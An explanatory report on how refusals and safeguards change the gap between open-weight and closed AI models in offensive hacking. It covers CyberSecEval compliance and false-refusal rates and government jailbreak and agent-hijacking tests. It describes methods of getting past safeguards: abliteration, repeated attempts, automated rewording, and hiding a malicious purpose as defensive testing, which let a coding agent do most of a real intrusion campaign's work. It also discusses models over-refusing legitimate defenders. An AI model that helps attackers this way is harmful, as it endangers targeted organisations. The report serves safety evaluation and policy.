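# How Refusals and Safeguards Change the Gap Between Open-Weight and Closed AI Models in Offensive Hacking

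## What a model can do and what an attacker can get from it

Offensive hacking means breaking into computer systems, whether to do harm or to test their security at the owner's request. It includes finding flaws in software, writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to take control of a machine) and moving from one machine to another across a network. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now do much of this work. A model with ordinary software tools can run a command, read the result and try something else, and it can repeat this for hours unattended.

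Researchers and governments measure models' hacking ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A high score shows that a model can do the tasks, but an attacker may not be able to get that help from it, because developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and often add other safeguards.

### Open-weight models, closed models and their safeguards

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called parameters or weights, and they determine what text the model produces. A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify the file. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is one example. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude models, keeps the file private, and everyone else sends requests to a service that the developer or a partner runs.

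The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation in the government's science and technology department, has tested models for hacking ability since 2023, and the strongest have consistently been closed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a similar gap for the later GLM-5.3.

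A refusal occurs when a model declines to do what a user asks. Developers train models to refuse, so the behaviour is stored in the weights, which makes it a model-level safeguard. Instead of a refusal rate, testers often report the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out or answers helpfully. Models also refuse some legitimate requests, such as those from a company testing its own network. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that a model refuses.

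System-level safeguards run outside the model, on the provider's servers. They include classifiers (programs that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse), account monitoring, identity checks and bans. Refusals and system-level safeguards can fail separately. A user may get past a refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, yet still be flagged by a classifier or lose the account a week later.

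Monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, as AISI points out, and a developer gives up that control by publishing the weights. Trained refusals come with the weights, but anyone who downloads the model can remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including retraining the model for harmful uses and undoing its earlier safety training. Another is abliteration, which means editing the parameters so that the model largely stops refusing. A company with a closed model can tighten a filter the day after someone gets past it, or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

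Open-weight models sometimes run behind system-level safeguards, because their developers and other companies offer them as hosted services and can filter inputs and outputs. These safeguards do little to stop a determined user, who can switch hosts or run a private copy.

### Maximum, as-served and refusal-adjusted capability

In a hypothetical example, a closed model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks when its developer switches the safeguards off. This is its maximum capability. A member of the public then signs up and submits the same 100 tasks. The model declines some, a classifier cuts off others, and 15 get done. This is the model's as-served capability, meaning what it achieves in the version this user can reach, with safeguards on. If the user persists, rewording the declined requests and replacing accounts as the provider closes them, 35 tasks get done, but this takes some weeks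 and some money.

Refusal-adjusted capability is what a given attacker can get done with a model after accounting for refusals, safeguards and the resources needed to overcome them. It can be close to the model's capability as served or close to its maximum capability, depending on how good the safeguards are and what resources the attacker has to defeat them.

The figures should be much closer together for an open-weight model, because the public can get the whole model and remove any refusals it has. An open-weight model with a maximum score of 40 could therefore be more useful to the persistent user above than the closed model with a maximum of 60. These models are invented, and the most widely quoted scores do not settle whether real models behave the same way, because they are mostly maximum scores.

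### What the published scores measure

Many of the comparisons come from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Two tests recur in their work.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, turns 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into exploit-building tasks. Each task gives the model the flawed code and the patch that fixed it. The model can collect up to 16 "flags" per task, ranging from reaching the flawed lines to executing code of the attacker's choosing. Because the vulnerabilities are already public, the benchmark measures the ability to build exploits but not the ability to discover new flaws.

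The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network that AISI uses as a test range. A complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders planted a route through it. It is no longer AISI's hardest test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls it a "small, weakly defended company network" and describes a harder range, Zero Energy, which those two OpenAI models solved in every completed run.

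CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available ExploitBench flags and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 earned 40.7%. CAISI ran GPT-5.5, along with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, with system-level safeguards disabled to reduce refusals and measure maximal capability. The publicly available versions keep those safeguards on. An ordinary OpenAI customer therefore cannot count on getting the performance behind the 40.7% score, whereas anyone with enough hardware can run the same GLM-5.2 that scored 21.4%.

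CAISI had good reason to measure the maximum, because testers need it to judge how dangerous a model would be if its safeguards failed. Defenders need it to plan ahead. AISI cares about the gap between open and closed models partly because it gives defenders time to prepare before today's best hacking capabilities become available without the same protection. But the maximum does not measure what criminals can do with each model today. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) make this point in *Sovereign by necessity?* about the Kimi K3 assessment, where the testers also disabled the US models' system-level safeguards. They note that the comparison is therefore not with those models "as ordinarily served". The practice continued in December, when AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported the Zero Energy results with cyber safeguards disabled and warned that they do not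 reflect public deployment.

CAISI also tested safeguards by running the publicly available versions of the US models on ten ExploitBench tasks and counting how many messages each model completed before a refusal or a block stopped it. The capability scores are shares of flags, so a reader cannot subtract the message counts from them to get a refusal-adjusted figure.

CAISI also did not quite measure the models' maximum capability, because model-level safeguards stayed active in every model it tested and it tried no abliterated versions. This probably makes little difference to the open-weight scores. AISI found its own tests of open-weight models "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got around that.

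The software a tester builds around a model also affects its score. Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders to test its work or to keep going when it stopped early. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained a controllable foothold inside the V8 engine on 22 of the 41 bugs, up from 13, but the count for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. Lee and Brumley used GPT-5.5 and the other released models through the companies' general programming interfaces, which is closer to as-served capability than CAISI's set-up. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, however, because Lee and Brumley counted bugs and CAISI counted flags.

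### Who is asking

As-served capability also varies from one user to the next. In an extreme case in June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, Woodward and Rogoyski write, so it switched both models off for everybody. Later that month the government allowed one of them, Mythos 5, back to roughly 100 vetted US organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*, while Fable 5, the version open to general sign-up, stayed offline.

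Most differences between users are less stark. The table sketches four of them; real people and groups will straddle the rows.

| User | Access | Skill | Money | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Public versions of closed models; hosted open-weight models | Little; cannot tell a sound exploit from a broken one | Enough for a subscription or a few runs | A personal computer |
| Skilled criminal | The same, plus illicitly resold access and modified open-weight models | Years of practice; can correct a model's mistakes | Enough for repeated attempts and lost accounts | Rented servers |
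| State team | All of these, plus cover identities and privately adapted models | Specialists in each stage of an attack | Rarely the limit | Its own or rented data-centre chips |
| Vetted defender | Less restricted closed models, by agreement with the provider | Professional | A corporate or public budget | The provider's servers |

Price does not separate these users much. At advertised prices, a long run on one of AISI's ranges costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, according to AISI. Even the Zero Energy attack cost only $168 in GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). A novice could afford that but lacks the version of the model that AISI had, with the safeguards off.

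Hardware is a bigger obstacle for anyone who wants a private copy of a strong open-weight model. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. CAISI ran it in a compressed format that takes about one byte per parameter, so the weights alone take up about 750 gigabytes, more than any one of the data-centre chips CAISI used can hold. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is nearly four times as large, at 2.8 trillion parameters. A criminal can rent machines with enough memory by the hour, but a novice will more likely use somebody else's hosted copy and accept whatever filters and logs come with it.

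Skill makes it easier to get past a model's refusals, and it also raises what the model achieves afterwards, because a person who understands the attack can steer the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. The barrier for everyone else may be lower than this suggests, since one capable person can remove the safeguards and share the modified model. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant says that within days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily it could be jailbroken. Criminals can use closed models too. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports a warning from the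 UK's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers are connecting their hacking software to cheap open models and "illegal API resellers".

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used its coding agent with the safeguards on, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the operators presented their work to the agent as defensive security testing, and that the agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The trained refusals failed, but Anthropic could detect the campaign because the group was working on servers the company could monitor. With an open-weight model on its own machines, the group would have given up some capability but avoided that risk. A refusal-adjusted figure for a state team therefore has to account for the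 risk of exposure, which matters far less to a teenager trying things out.

Vetted defenders can use more of a model's maximum capability than other users can. Developers also make models specifically for security work. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) describes one that OpenAI designed for finding and patching vulnerabilities, with stricter guardrails against misuse. Defenders without either kind of access get the public version, and every false refusal hurts only them.

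Closed models' lead in maximum capability is well documented, and defenders with privileged access may get most of the benefit. How much of that lead remains for an attacker, who has to choose between a stronger model that resists misuse and a weaker one that mostly complies?

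## Compliance rates in Meta's CyberSecEval tests

An attacker's ability to use a closed model's lead depends partly on how often the model refuses. Meta, which develops the open-weight Llama models, published one of the earliest large tests of this in December 2023, as part of a suite called CyberSecEval. Its researchers sent language models 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks and counted the helpful answers. Meta has since released three more versions of the suite, and other researchers still run the test on newer models. Reported compliance rates range from below 1% to 98%. Differences in how researchers judge the answers may matter as much as differences between the models.

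### From request to score

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) observed in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* that code is not malicious in itself. A script that encrypts someone's home directory can protect the owner's files or form part of a ransomware attack. The researchers therefore tested models with requests that openly state a malicious purpose.

The requests cover ten categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of the techniques attackers use. Security engineers wrote three kinds of sentence fragment: openings, contexts and references to techniques in the catalogue. The researchers joined these in every possible combination and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model rewrite the results to make them more varied and complex. The final set has 100 requests per category. A typical one is for a script that scans a network for services an attacker could take over remotely.

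The model under test answers each request three times. A pattern matcher looks for refusals, and answers that do not match go on to two further models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model writes a commentary on what the answer would mean for an attack. Then CodeLlama-13b, a smaller model specialised in programming, reads the answer and the commentary and decides whether the answer is malicious or benign. The final score is a simple fraction:

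compliance rate = answers labelled malicious ÷ all answers

Refusals count as benign. So do answers that attempt the task but would not help an attacker.

The researchers checked the pipeline by manually reviewing 465 randomly chosen answers. Of the answers the pipeline labelled malicious, 94% were helpful to an attacker, and it caught 84% of all the helpful answers. Misses outnumbered false alarms, so the measured compliance rates are a little low. If the same error rates hold across the whole test, a measured rate of 52% corresponds to a true rate of about 58%.

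### Coding models complied more

That 52% was the average for the first test's seven models, which came from Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama families and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. (The paper's summary gives 53%.) Bhatt and colleagues chart each model's rate but draw no conclusion about how open-weight models compare with closed ones. They stress that the Code Llama models, which Meta specialised for programming, complied more often than the general-purpose Llama 2 models, which are also open-weight.

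They suggest two reasons: Code Llama may have had less safety training, and it was better at coding, so it could do more of what the requests called for. The scoring gives a model that tries to write an attack script and fails the same "benign" label as one that refuses, so of two equally willing models, the one better at coding will have the higher compliance rate.

The models complied least often with requests for "evasion", which means hiding on a compromised system, and "execution", which means getting the attacker's code to run. They complied most often with requests for "discovery" and "recon", such as finding machines on a network. The gap between the two pairs was 34 percentage points. Network administrators do discovery work every day, so those requests were more plausibly innocent. Bhatt and colleagues write that models refused more often when a request could plausibly have a benign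 use, which is hard to reconcile with their results by category.

### The false refusal rate

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test in March and April 2024 on Llama 3, Code Llama, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. Average compliance fell to 28%, and the gap between the categories shrank to 10 points. The researchers credit developers' safety training, since models are unlikely to refuse technical requests outright without it. This is plausible, but some of the fall may come from the change in which models were tested.

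The Llama 3 models had the lowest compliance rates, but they are open-weight, so anyone who downloads them can remove their refusals. Meta built both the models and the test, which is a reason for some caution. Bhatt and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison with GPT-4 is uneven, because OpenAI may run extra safeguards around its model, while the Llama scores reflect trained refusals alone.

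A model could get a perfect score on the attack requests by refusing everything. Version 2 therefore introduced the false refusal rate, which Meta measures with a second set of requests, 750 in the current release. These requests sound like attacks but have no malicious intent, and many concern defence. For example, both attackers and the people responsible for a machine use port scanning to check which of its services are reachable.

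Several models refused fewer than 15% of the borderline requests, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. It also complied with far fewer attack requests than earlier Code Llama models, so it had looked like a success on those requests alone. A security team using it would have had most of its legitimate requests refused too. Bhatt and colleagues found the trade-off between safety and usefulness small overall, because many models refused most attack requests and still helped with most borderline ones. Other researchers' later test sets also measure safety and usefulness together, a practice that *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 sets of malicious-code requests, traces back to version 2.

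Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) report newer false refusal figures in *PurpCode*, a project to train safer coding models. They replaced Meta's pattern matcher with a language model, which they considered more accurate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 failed to give an appropriate answer to 3.9% of the borderline requests and OpenAI's o4-mini to 7.5%. Among open-weight models, the figures were 6.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 22.5% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. All the models had instructions to follow general safety rules, which may have made them more cautious than usual. Even so, the figures give little support to the idea that closed models always wrongly refuse defenders more often than open-weight ones.

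### A willing model that helped little

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) kept both sets of requests and added a system-level safeguard, Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta released with the Llama 3 models. When the classifier screened both requests and answers, harmful answers fell by 50.4% for Llama 3 405B, the largest model in the family, and by 53.9% for the 70B model. But this setup also had a false refusal rate of 10%, compared with 2% when the classifier screened only answers.

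Version 3 also tested whether a model's help was useful to human attackers. Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees, half experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that background. Each participant spent an hour attacking a practice machine using a search engine for help, then an hour attacking a different machine of similar difficulty using the search engine and an unmoderated Llama 3 405B. Participants tried to gain full control of each machine, and the researchers divided the attack into four phases, starting with a network scan.

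The novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished all four phases in the hour. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The hour with the model always came second, so practice may have improved participants' results or sessions running late may have worsened them. Most novices said the model helped them learn faster.

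In a separate experiment, four models attacked a Windows server on their own across 85 runs. The researchers gave each model a list of leaked passwords, one of which worked. Llama 3 405B, again unmoderated, found open ports and running services with little trouble, but every exploit it tried failed. None of the four models, which included GPT-4 Turbo, completed a task the researchers had rated high-risk. Models had also done poorly on small exploit-writing puzzles in version 2. Most scored zero on the puzzles about SQL injection, which means inserting commands into a database through its input, and GPT-4 scored 20%.

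A model with its moderation removed gave people no measurable advantage and could not break in by itself. The compliance test would not have detected this, because nobody runs the code that the models write. A broken script that looks right can get the same "malicious" label as a working one. In the extreme case, a weak model could answer all 1,000 requests with plausible but broken scripts and score close to 100%, yet be almost useless to an attacker.

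Version 3's findings on capability are out of date, and even at the time they probably underestimated what the models could do with better software around them. Wan and colleagues cite a Google project, Naptime, that raised scores on version 2's exploit puzzles by up to 20 times by giving models tools and several steps to work in. The models themselves have also improved greatly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they were at apprentice level in 2023 and began to complete expert-level hacking tasks in 2025. By 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were succeeding almost every time on the longest tasks in one of the institute's test suites, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A model that complies today can therefore give an attacker far more help than Llama 3 could, even if the two have the same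 compliance rate.

### What version 4 changed

Version 4 shifted the emphasis towards defence. Meta says it is meant to encourage better tools for defenders, and its main addition is AutoPatchBench, which tests whether a model can repair security flaws automatically. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) added tests of malware analysis and of drawing conclusions from reports on attackers. The suite still includes the attack requests, the borderline requests and the autonomous attack test. Meta lists no equivalent of the human study, which was never part of the automated suite.

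Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4* documents an adaptation of Meta's tests that the UK government publishes for its own testing software. The adaptation keeps the compliance and false refusal tests but leaves out two others that had been prototyped. The autonomous attack prototype returned invented results for the model's commands instead of running them on a real target, and the patching prototype could not confirm that a patch worked.

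### One test, very different rates

Five sets of results show how far the compliance rate can move.

| Run | Models | Compliance rate | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues, 2023 | Seven from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families | 52% on average | Original judging method |
| Bhatt and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 3, Code Llama, GPT-4, Gemini Pro | 28% on average | Newer models |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.3% to 3.2% | New judge; models told to follow safety rules |
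| Inspect Evals, April 2026 | Four GPT-5-series models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 4% to 35% | Only 23 of the 1,000 requests |
| Halloran, 2026 | Six small open-weight models | 59% to 98% | Judged on whether the answer aids the attack's goal |

Liu and colleagues replaced the judge because they found the original "overly strict". It often wrongly flagged answers that explained a concept but gave an attacker nothing to act on. Their own judge rated between 96.8% and 99.7% of answers as safe for each of the five models they compared, and they concluded that the test was saturated. But they had also instructed the models to follow safety rules, and an attacker who controls the set-up would leave those instructions out. The near-perfect scores of the three open-weight models are therefore weak evidence of how a privately run copy would respond.

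At the other end of the range, *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) reports that an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B gave helpful answers to 98.1% of the attack requests, although it refused 98.4% of requests in a more general harmful set. Its safety training may have covered hacking poorly, or the judge may have rated answers too leniently. Either way, the 98.1% figure is hard to square with the failures of the much larger Llama 3 405B in CyberSecEval 3, because an 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have given effective help with 98% of cyberattacks.

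The Inspect Evals run is a check that the software works and is too small to rank models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each gave eight answers that the judge labelled malicious. That is 35% of the 23 requests, but with so few requests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to just over a half. Models with the same compliance rate can also treat users quite differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 10 requests, while GPT-5.4 refused none and gave 15 other answers, all attempts or explanations that the judge considered benign.

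All of these runs, like the original tests, use single messages in English whose malicious purpose is usually plain. Real attackers can hide their purpose, as the group that used Anthropic's coding agent did in 2025 by presenting its work as defensive testing. They can also try again after a refusal. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B gave safe answers to 91.8% of plainly worded requests, but to only 14.1% when an automated search kept adjusting the wording. A low compliance rate on blunt, one-off requests can therefore make a model look much safer than a persistent user would find it. But the tests also exaggerate the danger, because they don't check whether the model's help works. These two errors will not cancel exactly, because their size depends on the model and the user.

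Another problem is that the test questions are public. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of the cost of AI security work, found that some models could recover answers to a public set of security investigations without using the tools they were supposed to need. Such leaks inflate scores on capability tests. They may also make a model look safer on a compliance test, because a developer who trains on the published attack requests, knowingly or not, teaches the model to refuse those particular wordings. Liu and colleagues screened their training data for overlap with CyberSecEval, but other developers may not have. Meta generated version 2's exploit puzzles at random to prevent memorisation, but the attack requests are a fixed list.

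Much of the published criticism of CyberSecEval concerns its tests of whether models write insecure code, so it does not directly affect the compliance rates. Hariharan, Majid and colleagues found in *Rethinking CyberSecEval* that many of the code samples contained comments referring to the insecure practice. Removing the comments raised models' scores by 12.2% to 22.2%. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) object that the specifications for the coding tasks are unclear and impractical.

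### How researchers use the suite now

In 2025 and 2026, researchers have mostly used CyberSecEval as one check among several. Liu and colleagues used it to show that their training method made a model neither less safe nor needlessly cautious, and Halloran used it to compare versions of the same model. Both uses are reasonable because the requests and the judge stay fixed while the model changes. The compliance rates are much less suitable for estimating how often an attacker will get help.

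Assessments of dangerous capability rely on other tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) bases its judgement of the cyber risk from Meta's Code World Model on knowledge questions and practical hacking challenges. Refusals complicate these tests too. Some models described the steps of a challenge in general terms but did not attempt them. The evaluators thought this might be a result of safety training, but it is hard to distinguish from a lack of skill based on the responses alone.

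Testing companies are also replacing hacking benchmarks that have become too easy, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Most of the new benchmarks measure what models can do, not whether an ordinary user could get them to do it. *CyberDualEval* (November 2026) measures both. It scores models on helping with acceptable requests and refusing risky ones, and checks whether the help succeeds.

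## Compliance tests by governments and independent evaluators

Governments and independent groups have run two kinds of compliance test, which can give different results for the same model. In the first, as in Meta's suite, the evaluator sends a single request that states a malicious purpose and scores the answer. In the second, the evaluator gives the model tools and a long technical task, mentions no harmful purpose, and records whether the model stops. The second kind is closer to the work of an attacker who hides the purpose. In the summer of 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests in the first kind of test but, in the second, never refused a task that involved building an exploit.

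### DeepSeek with a public jailbreak

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them with three closed US models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4, and one open-weight US model, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a test that combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, which suggests that the other two DeepSeek models did no better.

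TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's models complied with 95 to 100% of requests, which included phishing and malware, while US models complied with 5 to 12%. NIST's figure of 94% is just below the DeepSeek range, perhaps because the two sources count different degrees of help. That difference is very small compared with the gap between DeepSeek's models and the US ones.

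TechRepublic adds that CAISI ran the models' weights locally rather than using the vendors' services. This can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of the other three. The 8% may therefore reflect safeguards on the closed models' servers as well as trained refusals.

If the 5 to 12% range covers all four US models, gpt-oss resisted public jailbreaks about as well as the closed models did. Resistance to jailbreaks would then depend mainly on how developers train their models, regardless of whether they later publish the weights. In a later comparison by CAISI, gpt-oss outscored all three DeepSeek models on both hacking benchmarks, so it was not safer than them merely because it was less capable.

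NIST's summary reports R1-0528's compliance only for requests that used the jailbreak. Without a figure for the same requests sent plainly, readers cannot tell whether the model complied because of the jailbreak or would have complied anyway. The political setting is also a reason for some caution, since CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the evaluation as showing that "American AI dominates".

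### Thirty requests and thirty jailbreaks

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, completed in July 2026, measured compliance both with and without jailbreaks. CAISI wrote 30 requests for hacking help and kept them private, so developers could not train on them as they could on Meta's published list. The requests cover devising attacks, developing exploits and malicious payloads, sabotage, and evading common defences. Like Meta's, each request states a malicious or unauthorised purpose.

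The test had three steps:

1. CAISI sent each model the requests as written, and another model judged whether each response was "fully compliant".
2. It tried 30 publicly available jailbreaks on each model and reported the results for the most effective one. The best jailbreak could therefore differ from model to model.
3. It scored how much relevant detail the responses contained, using a separate marking guide for each request. The score is the percentage of relevant keywords that appear in the response.

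The third step exists because a jailbroken model may stop refusing and still write nothing useful. If a marking guide lists ten keywords, a response containing eight scores 80% and a vague one containing two scores 20%, even if neither includes a refusal.

GLM-5.2 complied with what CAISI calls "a low percentage" of requests, with or without a jailbreak. The best jailbreak also tended to make its responses less detailed. CAISI concludes that the model is moderately robust to public jailbreaks, and potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. The 94% figure for R1-0528 is therefore a poor guide to Chinese open-weight models in general. The finding is also some evidence that CAISI is impartial, because it partly favours a Chinese developer.

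The loss of detail has at least two possible explanations. Many jailbreaks put the request inside a story, a role or an odd format, and the model may respond more to that framing than to the question. Alternatively, the model might flatly refuse an obvious jailbreak, whereas it would have declined a plain request but still explained the subject in general terms, using some of the keywords. Average detail would fall in both cases, but the attacker would have got past the refusal only in the first.

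The test has only 30 requests, so its compliance rates are imprecise. A model that fully complied with three would score 10%, but its true rate on similar requests could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Small differences between two models' scores are therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

Reporting the best of 30 jailbreaks can also inflate the score by chance. If each jailbreak worked on 10% of requests, independently of the others, the highest score on a set of 30 requests would be about 22% on average. CAISI guarded against this in another part of the assessment by selecting attacks on one set of scenarios and scoring them on another, but it does not mention such a split in its description of the jailbreak test. Such luck would have made GLM-5.2 look more compliant, so it cannot explain the low rate.

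A more serious limitation is that the jailbreaks came from a public list. An attacker can adapt a prompt to the model, and developers can train against jailbreaks already in circulation. The same assessment's tests of agent hijacking show why this matters. In these tests, a third party hides instructions in an email, a document or a calendar entry that the model reads while working for an innocent user. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models.

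Qwen3-32B's resistance weakened when Liu and colleagues let an automated search adjust the wording. CAISI reports no such search for its 30 malicious requests, so GLM-5.2's resistance might have weakened under one too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of the later GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, although they work for Anthropic, a competitor, and used different tests.

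CAISI does not test safeguards in every model evaluation. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only capability and cost. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model in the same family as Kimi K2.6, covers capability, adoption and political censorship. The censorship results show that a model's trained behaviour can vary with the language of the request. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English. A compliance rate for hacking requests measured in one language may likewise not hold in another.

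### Ten exploit-building tasks

CAISI's agentic test measures how many messages pass before the model refuses to continue or a safeguard blocks it, on ten ExploitBench tasks with a limit of 300 messages each. The score is the average over the ten tasks, and a lower score means that the refusal or block came sooner.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks. Ten is too few to show that it never would, since a model that refuses a quarter of such tasks has about a 6% chance of refusing none out of ten. But GLM-5.2 also never stopped partway through a task, though each one gave it many chances to do so as its work on the exploit advanced.

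The average is harder to interpret for a model that does get blocked. For example, a classifier might cut one model off immediately on five tasks and never interrupt it on the other five, for an average of about 150 messages. Another model might get halfway through every task before it stops, and also average 150. The first might give an attacker five finished exploits and the second none. The timing of a block also matters, because the attacker keeps whatever the model produced before it.

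CAISI tested the public versions of the closed models (GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8), including any specialised classifiers the developers had added. It ran the open-weight models with no added safeguards, as someone with a private copy would. This set-up reflects the choice an attacker has, but it does not allow a fair comparison of trained refusals, because the message count does not show whether a closed model stopped by itself or a classifier stopped it.

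The safeguard tests also leave out Mythos Preview, which had the highest ExploitBench score in CAISI's capability tests. Fasano and colleagues explain that Anthropic had released it only to selected defenders, so there was no public version to test.

### Why the two tests disagree

CAISI attributes the difference in GLM-5.2's behaviour to framing. The model's safeguards respond to openly malicious requests, but do not fully prevent it from helping with offensive work when the request does not sound malicious. This explanation is reasonable, because a security researcher could set the same exploit-building task for legitimate reasons. But the two tests differ in form as well as in stated purpose, and CAISI's assessment covers only two of the four possible combinations of form and purpose.

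| | Malicious purpose stated | No malicious purpose stated |
|---|---|---|
| Single request | GLM-5.2 refused most | Not tested |
| Long task with tools | Not tested | GLM-5.2 refused none |

The form of the task might itself affect whether a model refuses. In a long task, the model spends most of its messages compiling code, running it and reading error reports, which looks much like ordinary programming. It might continue even if the first message had stated a criminal aim. Evaluators could test this by adding a malicious purpose to the ExploitBench tasks and removing the purpose from the 30 single requests.

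Whether models refuse because of a request's stated purpose or its form would affect how much protection trained refusals offer. If purpose matters most, refusals stop people who say what they are doing, but others can avoid them by leaving the purpose out. If form matters most, even an attacker who hides nothing may get help if the work is presented as a long task with tools.

Tests in which the user states their purpose are still useful because some requests are hard to disguise. A request to build an exploit for a known browser flaw can pass for research, but a request for a plan to sabotage a particular company's machines is hard to present as innocent. Novices may also be less likely to know that they should hide their purpose, or how to break an attack into harmless-looking parts.

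It is also unclear whether a model should refuse the ExploitBench tasks. CAISI treats GLM-5.2's willingness to do them as a gap in its safeguards, but a refusal would hinder a defender who needs to know whether a flaw is exploitable. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for download, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI's safeguard tests include no set of legitimate requests, so they cannot measure how much a stricter model would hinder defenders. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a dashboard that separately tests models on legitimate security questions they should answer.

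### What other evaluators found

DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals in AISI's tests, which a few repeat attempts got around, show how little such refusals can matter. They came mainly in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. If a model refuses a request with probability *r*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting help at least once in *n* attempts is:

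1 − *r*ⁿ

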